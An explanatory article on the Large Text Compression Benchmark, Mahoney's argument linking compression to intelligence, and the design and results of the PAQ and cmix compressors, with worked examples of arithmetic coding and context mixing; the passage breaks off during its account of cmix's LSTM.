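# The Large Text Compression Benchmark and the PAQ and cmix compressors

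## The benchmark and the argument that compression measures intelligence

The Large Text Compression Benchmark is a public ranking of lossless data compression programs, which shrink a file and can later restore it exactly. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney started it on 10 May 2006 and still maintains it. Every program compresses the same piece of the English Wikipedia, and the smallest result ranks first. Mahoney's stated goal is to encourage research in artificial intelligence and natural language processing, because he holds that a program can compress text well only if it can predict what people write. PAQ, a family of programs Mahoney began, and Byron Knoll's cmix achieved many of the best results of the first fifteen years by blending the predictions of many models. In January 2021 a program built on a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, took first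 place.

### The test files and the ranking rules

Mahoney took both test files from the start of the Wikipedia dump of 3 March 2006. The file enwik8 is the first 100 million bytes, and enwik9 is the first billion. According to Mahoney's *About the Test Data*, enwik9 holds 243,426 article titles, of which 85,560 only redirect to another title. The text is in XML, and the articles keep their links, tables, timestamps and contributors' names. Near the middle of enwik9, a long run of articles on American towns compresses far better than the rest. Someone apparently generated these articles by program from census tables.

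A program's score is the size of its compressed enwik9 plus the size of a zip archive containing the decompressor and any other files it needs, such as a dictionary. Results on enwik8 appear in the table but do not affect the ranking. Mahoney's *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* set no limit on time, memory or disk space, and they allow a program tuned so closely to enwik9 that it fails on every other file. Top-ranked programs win no prize money, according to Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* page.

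Mahoney (2006) explains in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that the benchmark counts the decompressor's size because a contestant could otherwise put a copy of enwik9 in the decompressor and submit an empty compressed file. The decompressor must also run without a network connection, and renaming the compressed file must not change the output, so contestants cannot hide data online or in the filename. A secret test file would also have kept contestants from storing the text in the decompressor, but Mahoney wanted results that anyone could verify. Because the total size includes the decompressor, it is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of enwik9, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the file. No general method can compute that length, so contestants cannot know how much room for improvement remains.

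The AI researcher Marcus Hutter funds the related Hutter Prize, which pays for better compression of the same text under strict limits on time, memory and hardware. According to the prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* page, a program that beats the record on enwik9 by some percentage earns that percentage of a nominal 500,000 euros.

### From prediction to file size

A compressor consists of a model, which estimates the probability of each possible next symbol, and a coder, which gives shorter codes to more probable symbols. Mahoney (2010), in *Data Compression Explained*, treats coding as a solved problem. Nearly all the difference between strong compressors therefore lies in the model.

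The model never has to store a probability for every possible billion-byte file. It predicts one symbol at a time, and the chain rule of probability combines the predictions. For a string s made of the symbols s₁, s₂, … sₙ,

P(s) = P(s₁) × P(s₂|s₁) × P(s₃|s₁s₂) × … × P(sₙ|s₁…sₙ₋₁),

where P(s₂|s₁) means the probability of s₂ given that s₁ came before it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the best code for a string of probability P(s) has a length of log₂(1/P(s)) bits. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each symbol has its own price. A symbol that the model expected with probability 1/2 costs one bit. At probability 1/1024 the price is ten bits, and at 0.99 it is about a seventieth of a bit.

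Codes that give each symbol a whole number of bits cannot charge a seventieth of a bit. Arithmetic coding can, because it produces one number for the whole message. The coder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual symbol, then divides that part again using the next prediction. Suppose that the alphabet has only the letters e, h and t, in that order, and the message is "the":

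| Letter to code | P(e) | P(h) | P(t) | Range that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| h | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| e | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 to 0.85 |

The final range is 0.30 wide, which is P("the") = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75. The ideal length is log₂(1/0.30), or 1.74 bits. The shortest binary fraction inside the range is 0.11, which is 0.75 in decimal, so the coder writes the two bits 11. The decompressor makes the same first prediction, finds that 0.75 falls in the part for t, and recovers the t. It then makes the second prediction, finds 0.75 in the part for h, and continues until it has three letters. It needs to know the length, which most PAQ programs store separately. A model that gave every letter a probability of one third would leave a range of 1/27 and need about 4.75 bits. The rounding at the end adds at most one bit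 to the whole message, which is negligible in a file of a billion bytes.

The scheme works only if the compressor and the decompressor make identical predictions. Both can still update their models in the same way after each symbol, since both then have that symbol, so the compressed file does not need to contain anything the models learned.

Writers on compression usually report results in bits per character, meaning compressed bits divided by bytes in the original. "Character" here means a byte, although a Greek or accented letter can take up more than one. For enwik9, 125 million bytes is 1 bit per character, and saving one million bytes lowers the result by 0.008. The ordinary Info-ZIP program scores 322,649,703 bytes, or 2.58 bits per character.

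### Mahoney's argument

The argument that compressed file size measures intelligence starts from the language model, a component that several language technologies share. Given a sound x, a speech recogniser looks for the most probable string s, which by Bayes' rule is the one that maximises P(x|s) × P(s). The first factor, the acoustic model, hardly separates "recognize speech" from "reckon eyes peach" because they sound nearly alike. Only the language model, P(s), favours "recognize speech". Mahoney points out that character recognition and translation have the same form, with a different first factor. He calls text compression "AI-hard", which informally means that solving it would solve every other problem in its class, here the problems faced by systems that read or write text. The decomposition alone shows only that all these systems need P(s), and a speech recogniser would still need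 an acoustic model as well.

The bolder step concerns the imitation game, Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Suppose that a machine could compute P(s) for every string that people might write, including transcripts of conversations. For a question q and a possible answer a it could then compute

P(a|q) = P(qa) / P(q),

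where qa is the question followed by the answer. If qa is a tenth as probable as q alone, a person gives that answer one time in ten, and the machine can do the same. Since q may be a whole dialogue that ends in a question, the machine's answers would also fit what it had said before.

Mahoney assumes that the judge and the human contestant use the same P, and that the judge can recognise departures from P as reliably as he avoids them in his own speech. Mahoney argues that dropping either assumption only helps the machine, because a judge who expects people to differ will attribute small oddities to personality, and a judge who misses an odd answer cannot penalise it. This seems right, since with an exact P the machine's answers would come from the same distribution as a person's, and even a very shrewd judge could not tell them apart. Mahoney's earlier claim that humans must implicitly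 know P(s) because their speech and writing follow it is weaker. People can produce sentences according to a distribution without being able to evaluate it, and "P" for English at large describes a writer picked at random rather than any particular person.

An earlier version, Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, compares the two tasks more exactly. Let L, M and J be the probability distributions of the answers that the human, the machine and the judge would choose. The cross entropy

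H_J(M) = −Σ M(x) log₂ J(x)

is the average surprise, in bits, that the machine's answers cause a judge who expects J. Mahoney has the machine win when H_J(M) is less than H_J(L), so that its answers surprise the judge less than the human's do. A small case shows the consequence. Say that people answer some question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, and that the judge expects exactly this. The human's answers then carry 0.88 bits of surprise on average. A machine that always answers "yes" carries only 0.51, and it wins with a distribution that is plainly wrong.

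The same machine would be useless as a compressor, because it gives "no" a probability of zero and so has no code for it. The average code length is H_M(L), with the roles of M and L exchanged, and it is lowest only when M = L. Mahoney therefore concludes that optimal compression is a harder problem than the imitation game. This result depends on a judge who only scores answers by their probability. A live judge might well become suspicious of a contestant who always gave the most common reply.

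People pass the imitation game by definition but cannot compress a text file, which seems to undermine the argument. Mahoney answers that people are good at the hard part, which is judging how likely a text is. They can tell at once that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod". They cannot assign codes, because the person decompressing would need exactly the same probabilities, and no two people have them. Even one person's probabilities change as he learns and forgets. Computers are deterministic, so coding is a minor addition for them.

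Another objection is that human memory is lossy. Readers keep the ideas and discard the wording, so a test of intelligence might be expected to allow the same. Mahoney grants that a program that could restate a text in other words would be a powerful demonstration of AI, but human judges would have to grade the restatements, and he thinks the saving would be small. If a sentence has 1,000 equivalent wordings, ignoring the choice among them saves log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. For a 100-character sentence compressed to 1 bit per character, that is a tenth of the compressed size. The figure of 1,000 is only illustrative, but even a million wordings would save only about 20 bits. The Hutter Prize page adds that anyone can make a lossy compressor lossless by appending a table of corrections.

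### An exact model and a slightly smaller file

This argument applies to a machine that has the exact distribution P. The benchmark instead ranks programs whose probabilities are all somewhat wrong, by how wrong they are on average over a single file. Under the code length formula, doubling the probability of the correct symbol saves one bit, whether the symbol closes an XML tag or completes a chain of reasoning. If some piece of knowledge about the world settles 10,000 choices between two equally likely options in enwik9, it saves 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, and lowers the score by 0.00001 bits per character. Predicting timestamps better could easily save more.

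In the January 2026 talk *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) asks whether better-scoring systems are learning syntax, semantics "or just formatting", and whether they are really more intelligent. The question has some basis, since about 70% of the bytes in enwik8 were left when Mahoney stripped out tags, tables, link targets and punctuation. Mahoney had anticipated the complaint, and argued that the markup follows simpler rules than the prose and that a program must still model the prose. In his comparison, most of the best compressors reduced the cleaned text and the raw text to about the same fraction of their original size, usually within 3% of each other, so formatting does not seem to distort the overall ratio much. The comparison does not show what a late gain of half a percent consists of.

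A compression score is an average, so it can also hide rare failures. If only a millionth of the training text resembles the questions a judge would ask, a model could answer all of them badly with almost no increase in file size. The enwik9 file consists of encyclopedia articles and contains hardly any conversation. Only a perfect P over dialogues would guarantee good answers, and no score on this file could show that a model has one. Mahoney later made the claim more cautiously, saying that optimal compression would solve the AI problem "if it were computable".

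Mahoney also argues from a theorem about agents in general. Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that acts in an unknown environment to collect as much reward as possible. It considers every program that could be generating its observations and gives shorter programs more weight, so the shortest program consistent with the past dominates its predictions. Finding that program is the same problem as compressing the agent's history optimally, so Mahoney concludes that compression is "equivalent to general intelligence".

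Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXI as a combination of Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts, and sequential decision theory, which chooses actions. A text compressor has no counterpart to the part that chooses actions. AIXI is also uncomputable. Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, is computable, but its computation time grows as t × 2^l, where t limits the time and l the length of the programs it considers, so each extra bit of program length doubles that time. The theorem makes good prediction a plausible ingredient of intelligence, but it does not establish how bytes saved on enwik9 translate into ability at anything else.

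### Shannon's estimate and Mahoney's expectations

To say how good a score would be humanly good, Mahoney needed a figure for people, and he took it from an experiment of Shannon's. Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, published in 1951, had a subject guess the next letter of an unfamiliar passage, and guess again until correct. The text used 27 symbols, the capital letters and the space. With 100 preceding letters in view, the subject was right at the first guess in 80 cases out of 100. If qᵢ is the fraction of letters that took i guesses, the entropy per letter (the average number of bits that the best code would need) lies between

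Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i  and  −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

At 100 letters of context these came to 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. They differ because guesses show only how the subject ranks the letters. A letter he thinks 51% likely and one he thinks 99% likely are both first guesses, though their code lengths differ greatly.

In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney tried to narrow the gap by having a neural network compressor play the same game. He knew the compressor's true code length, so he could see where it fell between the two bounds. After 10,000 characters of Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd* it lay 91% of the way up from the lower bound, and after the whole novel 62.5%. Mahoney assumed that the fraction for English itself would be under 60%, which gave at most 1.0 to 1.1 bits per character. The estimate is a long extrapolation, because the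 compressor used only the last five letters as context. The rationale still uses "about 1 bpc", and adds roughly 0.25 for capitals and punctuation.

The human data are also limited. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment Using Mechanical Turk*, report that Shannon's only subject was his wife. They repeated the experiment online with 683 people and 172,954 predictions, using sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lowest upper bound they measured directly was 1.41 bits per character, at a context of about 70 characters, and extrapolating to unlimited context gave 1.22. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that modern language models fall within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context. On web text, the models' code length keeps falling as context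 grows to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. So 1 bit per character is a rough estimate for a reader who sees a paragraph or less, and English has no known lower limit at longer contexts.

A program also didn't need much understanding to get below Shannon's upper figure. In Mahoney's comparison on the cleaned Wikipedia text, which uses Shannon's 27 symbols, the early PAQ program paq8h reached 1.22 bits per character. According to Mahoney, no general-purpose compressor of the time modelled anything above the level of words. The program had some advantage in this comparison because it could learn from 713 million characters of similar text, including the town articles.

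In the rationale, Mahoney made several predictions that later results can test. He allowed contestants to write knowledge of English into their programs by hand, but predicted that programs that learned from the text would do better. He wrote that people had tried hand-coding for 50 years and had always failed because of the effort involved. His example was Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, which was then 22 years old. He called it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone, but guessed that it could, since a blind person can say what colour the sky is after hearing it from somebody else.

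Mahoney also expected that one gigabyte would be enough. A person who spends several hours a day reading, writing, talking or listening takes in about that much language in a lifetime. At 1 bit per character, the compressed file would be a billion bits, which matches both Turing's guess at the memory a successful machine would need and Thomas Landauer's 1986 estimate of human long-term memory. These coincidences are suggestive at best, and Mahoney notes that Turing never explained his number. Mahoney also wanted to avoid a larger file because a computer with a gigabyte of memory would have to discard statistics partway through, though he expected better hardware to relax this limit. He thought it more important that, with far more text, a program could simply count how often a sentence occurs, whereas a person applies grammar and meaning to sentences never seen before. He feared that a bigger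 benchmark would produce worse models of language. The July 2009 version of his *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* keeps all these expectations unchanged.

Mahoney said it was not known whether the benchmark would lead to AI. He believed that a program that compressed the file as well as a human can predict it would have solved language modeling, but he cautioned that nobody had measured human prediction on this file. In the table of 25 March 2026, ten of the 215 ranked programs have totals below 125 million bytes, or 1 bit per character. Without a human score for enwik9, there is no way to tell from these totals whether any of the programs predicts the file better than a person would.

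## PAQ: mixing the predictions of many models

The PAQ programs are open source. They combine the predictions of many models into one probability, a method called context mixing. When Mahoney began the work that led to PAQ, the strongest text compressors used an older method, prediction by partial matching (PPM).

A context is the part of the earlier text that a model uses for its prediction, such as the last three bytes. PPM predicts mainly from the longest context that has occurred before. Knoll and de Freitas (2011), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Predictive Coding with PAQ*, give the example of a program that has just read "abracadabra" and uses contexts of up to two letters. The last two letters, "ra", have occurred once before, followed by "c". The program gives "c" a probability of 1/2 and reserves the other 1/2 for an "escape", meaning that a different letter comes next. After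 an escape, it uses the one-letter context "a" and gives "d" a probability of 1/7, so the total probability of "d" is 1/2 × 1/7, or 1/14.

According to Mahoney (2005), in *Adaptive Weighing of Context Models for Lossless Data Compression*, the main drawback of PPM is that its contexts must be unbroken runs of the most recent bytes. A good context for a pixel includes the pixel above it, and a useful context for text might be the previous whole word, ignoring capitalization. PPM cannot combine statistics from such contexts. It also has to estimate the probability of an escape, often from very few occurrences.

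### From a neural network to weighted counts

Mahoney's first programs, p5, p6 and p12, date from 2000. A neural network compressor that Schmidhuber and Heil built in 1996 had needed several days to compress 10 kilobytes. Mahoney (2000), in *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks*, describes a much simpler network. It has no hidden layer, so millions of inputs connect directly to a single output, which is the probability that the next bit is 1. A hash function maps each context to one input, so only a few inputs are active for any given bit, and the program adjusts only their weights. Mahoney puts the speedup at about 100,000 times. The p12 version added contexts made of whole words.

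These programs, like all their successors, predict one bit at a time. A byte takes eight predictions, and its probability is the product of the probabilities assigned to its eight bits. Because a bit has only two possible values, the program needs no escape symbol to signal a value it hasn't yet seen in a context.

For paq1, released in January 2002, Mahoney dropped the network. Each of its weights had come with a pair of counters that controlled the learning rate, and he realised that the counts could make the predictions by themselves. Each paq1 model outputs two numbers, n₀ and n₁, which measure its evidence that the next bit is 0 or 1. The program adds up the evidence from all models:

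S₀ = ε + Σ wᵢn₀ᵢ,  S₁ = ε + Σ wᵢn₁ᵢ,  p = S₁ / (S₀ + S₁),

where wᵢ is the weight of model i, p is the probability of a 1, and ε is a small constant that keeps the sums above zero. Larger counts have more influence. If one model has counted nine 1s and another a single 0, equal weights give p = 9/10. Mahoney fixed the weights by trial, giving a context of n bytes the weight (n + 1)². The longest contexts dominate, much as in PPM, but the shorter ones always contribute.

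The counts also give more weight to recent data. When a bit arrives, the program adds one to that bit's count and, if the opposite bit's count is above two, discards about half of the excess. After ten 0s and then five 1s, the counts are 2 and 5, so the model predicts a 1 with probability 5/7, compared with 1/3 under plain counting.

Fixed weights cannot suit every file. By paq6, at the end of 2003, the program adjusted them after each bit y:

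wᵢ ← max(0, wᵢ + (y − p)(S n₁ᵢ − S₁nᵢ) / (S₀S₁)),

where S = S₀ + S₁ and nᵢ = n₀ᵢ + n₁ᵢ. The second bracket is positive when model i gave a 1 a higher probability than the mixture did. If the bit is 1, that model's weight rises, and if the bit is 0, it falls. Serge Osnach had meanwhile added a final correction of the mixed probability in paq2.

On the Calgary corpus, a standard set of 14 files totalling 3.1 million bytes, Mahoney reports compressed sizes of 716,704 bytes for paq1, 702,382 for paq2 and 648,892 for paq6. The best PPM program without a dictionary in that comparison, slim, reached 658,494. Because paq6 also had many more models than paq1 and took about nine times as long, the adaptive weights account for only part of the gain.

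### How paq8 predicts a bit

Mahoney rewrote the program as paq7 in December 2005 and developed it into paq8 in early 2006. The new versions combined the models' predictions with a small neural network instead of adding counts, so each model now had to supply only a probability.

For each bit, every model first forms its context from the earlier text and the already coded bits of the current byte. One model might use the last four bytes, and another might use the letters of the current word and the previous word. A hash function converts the context into a position in a large table, since a separate entry for every possible context would not fit in memory. Each entry is a bit history, a one-byte summary of the 0s and 1s that have followed the context before.

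Another table converts each bit history into a probability, and the program corrects this table as it goes. Suppose that a context has occurred once, followed by a 1. From the counts alone, another 1 would seem certain. If contexts with this history are followed by another 1 only 80% of the time, the table entry moves towards 0.8. The program thus measures how reliable a short history is, a problem that also arises in PPM when estimating escape probabilities.

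A match model instead finds the most recent occurrence of a long context and predicts the bit that followed it, assigning that bit a higher probability when the match is longer.

The mixer then has to combine the probabilities. Mahoney points out that probability theory does not determine the answer. If one context gives a probability of 0.9 and another gives 0.6, the true probability when both occur together could be anything. The mixer therefore learns from the file how to weight them. It uses two functions that are inverses of each other:

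stretch(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),  squash(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The mixed probability is

p = squash(Σ wᵢ stretch(pᵢ)).

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of a 1, so the mixer adds up weighted logarithms of odds. A prediction of 0.5 has a stretched value of zero and does not affect the sum. Predictions near 0 or 1 have stretched values far from zero, so a confident model has more influence than an uncertain one.

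If two models predict a 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, and each has weight 0.5, their stretched values are 2.197 and 0.405. The weighted sum is 1.301, and squashing it gives 0.786. Plain averaging would give 0.75. If the bit is 1, coding it takes log₂(1/0.786), or 0.35 bits, with the mixed prediction and 0.415 with the average. If the bit is 0, it takes 2.22 bits with the mixed prediction and 2 with the average. A more confident prediction saves bits overall only if it is right often enough, so the weights have to adapt to how often that happens.

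After coding the bit y, the program changes each weight by

wᵢ ← wᵢ + λ × stretch(pᵢ) × (y − p),

where λ is the learning rate, typically about 0.01. If y is 1 in the example, the error y − p is 0.214. The first weight rises to 0.5 + 0.01 × 2.197 × 0.214 = 0.5047, and the second to 0.5009. The same two predictions would now give 0.788. A 0 would have lowered the weights to 0.4827 and 0.4968, a bigger change because the error was bigger.

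This rule is gradient descent on the code length, meaning that it moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the cost of the bit just coded. Measured with natural logarithms, that cost is

L = −ln p if y = 1,  L = −ln(1 − p) if y = 0.

Let x = Σ wᵢ stretch(pᵢ), so that p = squash(x). The slope of the squash function is p(1 − p). For y = 1, the derivative of L with respect to x is −(1/p) × p(1 − p) = p − 1. For y = 0, it is p. Both equal p − y. Since x changes by stretch(pᵢ) for each unit of wᵢ,

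∂L/∂wᵢ = (p − y) × stretch(pᵢ).

The update rule moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient. Using bits instead of natural logarithms would only multiply the gradient by a constant, which can be included in the learning rate. The weights need not add up to 1, and they can be negative. With both weights at 1, the two predictions in the example would combine to 0.93, which is higher than either prediction alone. This is reasonable if the models have independent evidence.

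The program keeps many sets of weights, because a single set would still have to suit every situation in the file. It selects a set using a small context, such as the previous byte, so the weights after a space can differ from those after a digit. It can also select by the length of the longest match, because a match model is more reliable when its match is long. The program updates only the selected weights, so the extra sets take up memory but add hardly any time.

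The March 2007 version, paq8l, has 552 prediction models and 3,080 weight sets in seven groups. For each bit, it selects one set from each group, computes seven mixed predictions, and combines them in a final mixer. Knoll and de Freitas calculate that it updates only 3,864 of the 1,700,160 first-layer weights per bit.

The last step before the arithmetic coder is Osnach's correction, known as secondary symbol estimation. It is a table indexed by a small context and the mixed probability, rounded to a few dozen levels. Initially the output equals the input probability. If the mixer keeps predicting 0.9 in a context where the bit is 1 in 95% of cases, the entry moves towards 0.95, usually by about 1% of the error each time.

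### What the changes gained on enwik8

Mahoney tested the main versions on enwik8. The option in the table is the memory setting, which early programs did not have.

| Program | Main change | Option | Memory (MB) | Compressed enwik8 (bytes) | Bits per character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p5 | Neural network, hashed contexts | none | 1 | 31,255,092 | 2.50 |
| p12 | Word contexts, more memory | none | 16 | 24,714,219 | 1.98 |
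| paq1 | Counts with fixed weights | none | 50 | 22,156,982 | 1.77 |
| paq6 v2 | Adaptive weights, final correction | -8 | 808 | 19,589,267 | 1.57 |
| paq8f | Neural mixer, learned bit-history probabilities | -7 | 854 | 18,289,559 | 1.46 |
| paq8hp12 | Word dictionary and tuning for enwik8 | -7 | 936 | 16,381,959 | 1.31 |

Much of the early gain came from memory, which grew more than 800-fold between p5 and paq6. The step from paq6 to paq8f is a fairer measure of design, since memory hardly changed and the compressed file shrank by 6.6%. Doubling the memory of paq8f saved only another 1.2%. The strong PPM program ppmonstr compressed enwik8 to 19,055,092 bytes using 1,700 MB of memory, which was better than paq6 but worse than paq8f, which used half as much memory. Compressing enwik8 took p5 under six minutes and paq8f almost two hours.

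### Rhatushnyak's dictionaries and the Hutter Prize

The largest improvement after paq8f came from Alexander Rhatushnyak's paq8hp series, twelve versions released between August 2006 and May 2007. He started from paq8h and tuned it for the Hutter Prize, which then used enwik8.

The programs replace common words with short codes before compression, a technique that Przemysław Skibiński brought to PAQ in 2005. In the early paq8hp versions, 80 words have one-byte codes, 2,560 have two-byte codes and 40,960 have three-byte codes. The codes shorten the text, so a context of a few bytes covers more words.

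Rhatushnyak also changed which word received which code. In paq8hp2 he grouped the 80 most frequent words by part of speech and sorted the rest alphabetically. In paq8hp3 he grouped the words with one-byte and two-byte codes by meaning or common suffix, and sorted the rest by their endings. In paq8hp4 he extended the grouping by meaning to words with three-byte codes. If related words have neighbouring codes, the first bits of a code identify the kind of word, and a model can predict those bits even when it cannot predict the exact word.

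Mahoney tested the effect by running only the word-replacement step of each program and compressing the output with ppmonstr. The dictionaries of the first four versions contain the same words.

| Preprocessor | Text (bytes) | Dictionary (bytes) | Total (bytes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| paq8hp1 | 18,322,077 | 81,190 | 18,403,267 |
| paq8hp2 | 18,266,424 | 81,190 | 18,347,614 |
| paq8hp3 | 18,197,797 | 107,583 | 18,305,380 |
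| paq8hp4 | 18,170,944 | 107,590 | 18,278,534 |

Without preprocessing, ppmonstr's output was 19,062,555 bytes, so replacing words saved about 3.5%. The changes from paq8hp1 to paq8hp4 saved another 124,733 bytes, or 0.7%. Dictionary order may not explain all of that, because Mahoney describes the first two dictionaries as identical. The changes from paq8hp2 to paq8hp4 saved 69,080 bytes, or 0.4%. The compressed text shrank by 95,480 bytes, but the compressed dictionary grew by 26,400 because a word list is easier to compress in alphabetical order.

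Over the same step, from paq8hp2 to paq8hp4, the output of the complete programs shrank by 2.0%. Either most of this gain came from other changes, or PAQ's models made better use of the new order than ppmonstr did. Mahoney's test cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that a person's knowledge of which words belong together saved a small but measurable number of bytes.

According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page, paq8hp5 won the first award in September 2006. Its total of 17,073,018 bytes, including the decompressor, was 6.8% below the paq8f baseline and earned 3,416 euros. In May 2007, paq8hp12 reached 16,481,655 bytes, a further 3.5% reduction, and earned 1,732 euros. Rhatushnyak also won the other two enwik8 awards, in 2009 and 2017. Dmitry Shkarin's PPM program durilca, an early competitor, took about 30 minutes, while PAQ entries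 took five hours or more. It beat the baseline by 1.5% but used 1,650 MB of memory, more than the prize allowed.

### The leaders on enwik9

The benchmark had no such memory limit, and durilca did much better on it. The table below, reconstructed from Mahoney's version tables and dated log, shows who led from 2006 to 2014. Each row gives the date of its first leading result, and the sizes include the decompressor.

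| Lead from | Program | Method | Total on enwik9 (bytes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 6 August 2006 | paq8h | Context mixing | 147,997,335 |
| 23 August 2006 | paq8hp1 to paq8hp4 | Context mixing | 142,683,760, falling to 138,387,220 |
| 16 October 2006 | durilca4linux_2 | PPM | 136,777,511 |
| About 13 December 2006 | paq8hp6 to paq8hp12 | Context mixing | 135,448,004, falling to 132,375,726 |
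| 21 February 2008 | durilca4linux_3 | PPM | 130,279,102, falling to 129,809,374 |
| 21 July 2009 | durilca'kingsize | PPM | 128,029,456, falling to 127,784,888 |
| 29 May 2014 | cmix v2 | Context mixing | 126,633,724 |

PAQ variants, which use context mixing, led this benchmark for most of 2006 and 2007, but a PPM program then held first place for more than six years. Context mixing still led most other rankings of the period.

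Memory partly explains why durilca'kingsize won. It used 13 GB, while paq8hp12 used 1.85 GB at its highest setting. But when Mahoney ran durilca4linux_3 on a computer with 2 GB, its best total was 131,889,891 bytes, still about 486,000 bytes smaller than paq8hp12's. That run took a little over an hour, while paq8hp12 took more than ten hours even on a newer machine.

The dictionaries probably mattered too. Shkarin organised his dictionary much as Rhatushnyak had, but the 2008 version contained about 124,000 entries, compared with 44,880 in paq8hp5. Mahoney noted that Rhatushnyak had chosen his dictionary's size for enwik8 and that a larger one would have helped on enwik9. On enwik8, paq8hp12 at its prize setting produced a slightly smaller total than durilca4linux_3, 16.48 million bytes compared with 16.63 million, including the decompressors.

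PPM had also changed by then, becoming more similar to PAQ. Shkarin's ppmonstr, on which durilca builds, averages the predictions of long contexts with those of shorter ones and applies secondary symbol estimation to the most probable byte.

PAQ also has less of an advantage on text than on other data. In Knoll and de Freitas's comparison on the Calgary corpus, paq8l averaged 1.73 bits per character and the best PPM program, also Shkarin's, averaged 2.04. On a scanned image the figures were 0.35 and 0.70, since PAQ can use the pixels above as context. On a Thomas Hardy novel they were 2.01 and 2.14, a difference of only 6%. A well-tuned PPM program with a good dictionary could make up that difference on Wikipedia.

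### PAQ8 as machine learning

Machine learning researchers rarely compared their methods with PAQ8, although it was one of the best sequence predictors available. Knoll and de Freitas attributed this to a lack of publications and to source code so heavily optimised that the algorithm was hard to extract. They worked out much of the design of paq8l from the code and described it in machine learning terms.

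In their account, each mixer is an ordinary logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from weighted inputs. The two layers of mixers resemble a neural network with one hidden layer, but they are trained differently. A conventional network uses backpropagation, which adjusts the hidden layer according to its effect on the final output. In paq8l, every mixer learns to predict the next bit by itself, and the final mixer combines the results. The learning rate stays constant, so the weights keep adapting when the data change.

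Knoll and de Freitas compare PAQ8's choice of weight sets to a "mixture of experts", in which a gating network learns to send each case to a specialised network. PAQ8 instead makes this choice using fixed rules written by its programmers. Knoll and de Freitas suggest that a learned rule might divide the data among the weight sets more evenly. They also recommend that researchers training slow recurrent networks adopt PAQ's practice of updating only a few selected weights.

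They also tried to improve paq8l with a more sophisticated learning method, the extended Kalman filter, which tracks how uncertain each weight is. They applied it only to the seven weights of the final mixer, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of weights. This lowered the average on the Calgary corpus from 1.7248 to 1.7233 bits per character. A better starting value for the same weights had already lowered it from 1.7270 to 1.7248, a slightly larger gain. They wrote that parts of PAQ8 still had no intuitive statistical explanation.

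To show what the model had learned, they turned paq8l into a text predictor and trained it on Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*. When a user typed "My name is B", it continued with "ay of Bengal". The model kept learning from what the user typed, so after the user had entered "My name is Byron Knoll." once, it completed the name correctly when the user began the sentence again. Its continuations followed local patterns of wording well but often made no sense as a whole. Even so, when Sutskever and colleagues tested recurrent neural networks on text prediction in 2011, the networks compressed text less well than PAQ8.

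## cmix: more models, an LSTM and reordered articles

Byron Knoll, who had analysed paq8l with de Freitas, began writing cmix in December 2013 and released it in April 2014. He started from the code of paq8l and paq8hp12any, a variant of Rhatushnyak's prize-winning program, and added more models and more layers of mixing. According to Mahoney, the first version needed about 21 GB of memory, compared with 1.85 GB for paq8hp12any, and took two days to compress enwik9. Its total of 128,926,723 bytes was still larger than that of the PPM program durilca'kingsize, but version 2 took first place six weeks later.

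### From a byte to a prediction

Knoll's *CMIX* describes version 20 of the program, which first replaces common English words with short codes, as paq8hp did. The 415,377-byte dictionary comes from phda, Rhatushnyak's 2017 Hutter Prize entry. After this step, a byte can be a letter, a punctuation mark or part of the code for a word.

The program then predicts the byte one bit at a time. For each bit, 2,090 models estimate the probability that it is a 1. Most come from paq8l and two later open-source programs of the same type, paq8pxd and fxcm. Two PAQ8 programs run inside cmix as models, and their predictions become inputs to cmix's own mixer.

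Another component predicts the whole byte. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads text in sequence and carries a learned memory from one step to the next. The memory consists of many cells, each holding a number. At every step the network computes a gate f, between 0 and 1, for each cell and updates the cell's value c:

new c = f × old c + (1 − f) × g,

where g is a value that the network computes from its latest input. Many LSTMs have separate gates for discarding old content and adding new content. Knoll coupled them, so a cell takes in new content only to the extent that it gives up the old. The LSTM's inputs include the byte predictions of a PPM model by Eugene Shelwien, which is why Knoll calls it a mixer.

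PAQ's programmers decide which parts of the earlier text each model uses, while an LSTM learns what to remember. It is trained by backpropagation through time, which traces an error back through the preceding steps and adjusts the weights that contributed to it. Like PAQ's mixers, the LSTM trains during compression, so the compressed file does not contain its weights.

The program turns a byte prediction into a bit prediction by adding up the probabilities of the bytes that are still possible. Suppose the LSTM gives the letter e a probability of 0.6, the letter a 0.3 and a space 0.1. Their codes are 01100101, 01100001 and 00100000. The first bit is 0 in all three. The second is 1 for both letters, so the LSTM predicts a 1 with probability 0.9. If that bit is 1, the space is no longer possible. The two letters first differ at the sixth bit, which is 1 for e, so the LSTM predicts a 1 there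 with probability 0.6/0.9, or 0.67.

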